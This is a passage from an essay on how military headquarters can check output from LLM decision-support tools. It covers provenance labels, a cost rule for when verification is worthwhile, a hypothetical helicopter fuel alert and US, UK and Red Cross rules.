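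Provenance needs to stay attached when text moves from a chat window to a report and then to a briefing slide. A label on each claim could record the original source, the time of the observation, whether a person observed it or a model inferred it, and who has checked it since. When software combines claims, the result should take the oldest relevant observation time and the weakest status. A conclusion that draws on the 22:00 maintenance records and the 02:25 runway message would therefore be labelled "as of 22:00". Two claims with the same original source would count as one report.

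A label reading "inferred by a chatbot, not checked" would have warned every officer who received the false report about the Chinese cargo ship, provided the reporting format had kept it. Formats often have no place for such a label, and analysts can delete it. A report form could make the label a compulsory field and record who changes it. Some sources are too secret to name to every reader, but a label can still give the age and type of the evidence. The label may still be lost when someone relays the report by telephone.

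The amount of checking should depend on what a mistake would cost. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is wrong, $c$ the chance that a check would reveal this, $L$ the harm from acting on the wrong answer and $D$ the harm from the delay, a check is worthwhile when

$$p\,c\,L > D.$$

With a 5% chance of error and a check that catches 80% of errors, $pc = 0.04$. A ten-minute telephone call is then worth making if the mistake would waste more than 250 minutes of work ($10/0.04$). A wrong list of spare parts may well waste less than that. Nobody can express the destruction of a school in minutes, but any sensible value is far above 250. The rule also covers alarms, where $D$ is large because people may die during the check. The officer should then take a reversible step at once, such as sending crews to shelter, and check afterwards.

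Staff also need practice at working without the tool. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research in which people who relied more on AI tools to think for them scored lower on critical thinking. This is a correlation, and people who think less critically may use the tools more. A stronger reason for practice is that an officer who has not built an aircraft list by hand for a year will be slow when the network fails and will find it harder to notice errors in a list on the screen. Working one shift in 20 without the tool would give up 5% of its benefit. On some of those shifts, the tool should instead keep running on stale data, because a visible failure doesn't test whether staff trust the tool too much.

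### One alert with ten minutes to decide

In a hypothetical example, four helicopters are due to leave a forward airfield at 14:30 to collect wounded soldiers. At 14:20 an alerting tool reports fuel contamination there and recommends cancelling the flight. According to the alert, two messages confirm the contamination and two helicopters are affected. People could die if the helicopters fly with contaminated fuel, because water in the fuel can stop an engine, or if the flight is cancelled unnecessarily and the wounded are left where they are.

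| Time | What the officer does | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Reads the original messages before the recommendation, and notes that he needs to know who has used the bad fuel | Anchoring on "cancel" |
| 14:21 | Orders the airfield to stop issuing fuel from that tank | Harm while he checks; the order is easy to reverse |
| 14:22 | Opens the recommendation and reads its provenance labels | One report counted as two; old data |
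| 14:23 to 14:26 | Telephones the fuel sergeant, while a colleague who has not seen the alert asks the crews by radio which tank they used | Facts missing from the summary |
| 14:27 | Decides, and sends the order with a note of who confirmed what | A guess that later readers take for a fact |

The labels show that both messages repeat one observation by the sergeant, and that the model inferred "two of the four" from a refuelling log last updated at 13:50. The officer learns from the sergeant and the crews that a third helicopter topped up from the same tank at 14:05. He sends the fourth for the most urgent cases and keeps the other three on the ground for testing.

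An officer who followed the recommendation would have cancelled a flight that could safely leave. One who overruled it but trusted the count would have sent up one helicopter with water in its tanks, and one who ignored the alert because last week's was false would have sent up three such helicopters. If neither the sergeant nor the crews had answered by 14:27, a rule agreed beforehand would have applied, for example that no helicopter leaves until its crew has confirmed where its fuel came from.

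The procedure takes seven of the ten minutes and needs two people, a telephone and a radio. If jamming prevented it, the officer would have to fall back on the rule. He also could not carry out the procedure for every alert, so a filter that reduces false alarms and a rule about consequences have to come first.

### What official rules require

The best-known US rule on military AI, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, mostly does not cover LLMs used in operation centres. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) says its purpose is to ensure that such weapons work as intended, stay within set areas and allow people to end an engagement. An LLM that summarises chat or lists serviceable aircraft is not a weapon system. The boundary is less clear for targeting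 software, because the directive counts weapons that cue possible targets to an operator as semi-autonomous. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI as such.

This may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring software such as Maven under the directive. It would also raise the question of whether an old database entry, like the one for the Minab school, needs the same testing as a missile. Gallego worries that a hurried rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgement. The order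 also revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

Decision support falls under the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which call for verification, monitoring and oversight. But these come from a 2021 memo, and the Government Accountability Office official who directed a review of them called it "not a department instruction". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the review, which the office published on 14 October. The office surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four said that their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of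 more than 300 are too few for reliable percentages, and some were at an early stage. The division that promotes the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026.

Targeting doctrine addresses over-reliance more directly. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026, and the new text warns the armed forces against depending too much on AI output without human oversight, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* notes that the doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Each headquarters still has to work out what oversight means when an officer has only ten minutes.

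More recent US changes mostly concern areas other than operations centres. On 30 September, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which prepares a new command for autonomous systems, and a Senate bill would create something similar, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A rule on software development that took effect on 8 September is a better model for operations centres. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the rule treats AI-written code as unverified input, requires a person to approve changes to critical functions and makes teams record which models they used. If CNN's sources are right about the lack of joint guidelines, code written by AI may now face stricter checks than intelligence reports written by AI.

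The UK's rules are broader. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence, so it covers tools that summarise reports as well as weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who are responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI, but a watch officer still needs local instructions on what to check.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommends that decision-support tools help people make the judgements that the law requires of them, without replacing those judgements. One reason this is difficult is that a tool's biases can grow stronger where they match the operator's own. Probasco and colleagues cite Michel's 2024 report for the committee on the risk of bias. The committee's recommendations are not binding, but armed forces must follow the law of war whether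 a target comes from a person, a database or an LLM.

### The objection that checks waste the time saved

Armed forces bought these tools for speed, and every check slows them down. According to the revised US doctrine, AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and the pace of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. On this view, a headquarters that takes ten minutes to check an answer will lose to an enemy that takes one. Delay can also cause deaths on one's own side, as it would among the wounded in the helicopter example.

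The objection is strongest when every decision gets the same check. Even then, 20 reviewers could do the 167 hours of work needed to check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours, which is short compared with the weeks planners spend preparing the operation. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, keeping another 20 as reviewers would use about 1% of the posts saved. The reviewers would need experience and access to the original sources, so finding 20 of them would be harder than it might seem.

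Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that if software produces a resupply plan in minutes, commanders can use the time saved to react faster or to review the plan and explore alternatives. In many cases, therefore, a headquarters can check the plan properly and still finish sooner than it did without the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides and who validates.

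Time for reviewing targets is hard to protect under pressure. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that Israeli forces used AI targeting tools with extensive oversight before October 2023 and stopped reviewing targets one by one afterwards. Kahn and colleagues doubt some of the reporting on these systems, but the incentive to cut checks under pressure is easy to understand. A commander can make checks harder to drop by setting the number of reviewers and the minimum time per target before the fighting starts, and by requiring a named officer to approve any reduction.

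If a missile will arrive in two minutes, nobody has time to check the warning by telephoning a squadron or asking a colleague to read the raw reports. The headquarters has to do its checking in advance, by testing the warning system on known attacks and harmless events and deciding which responses each warning can trigger.
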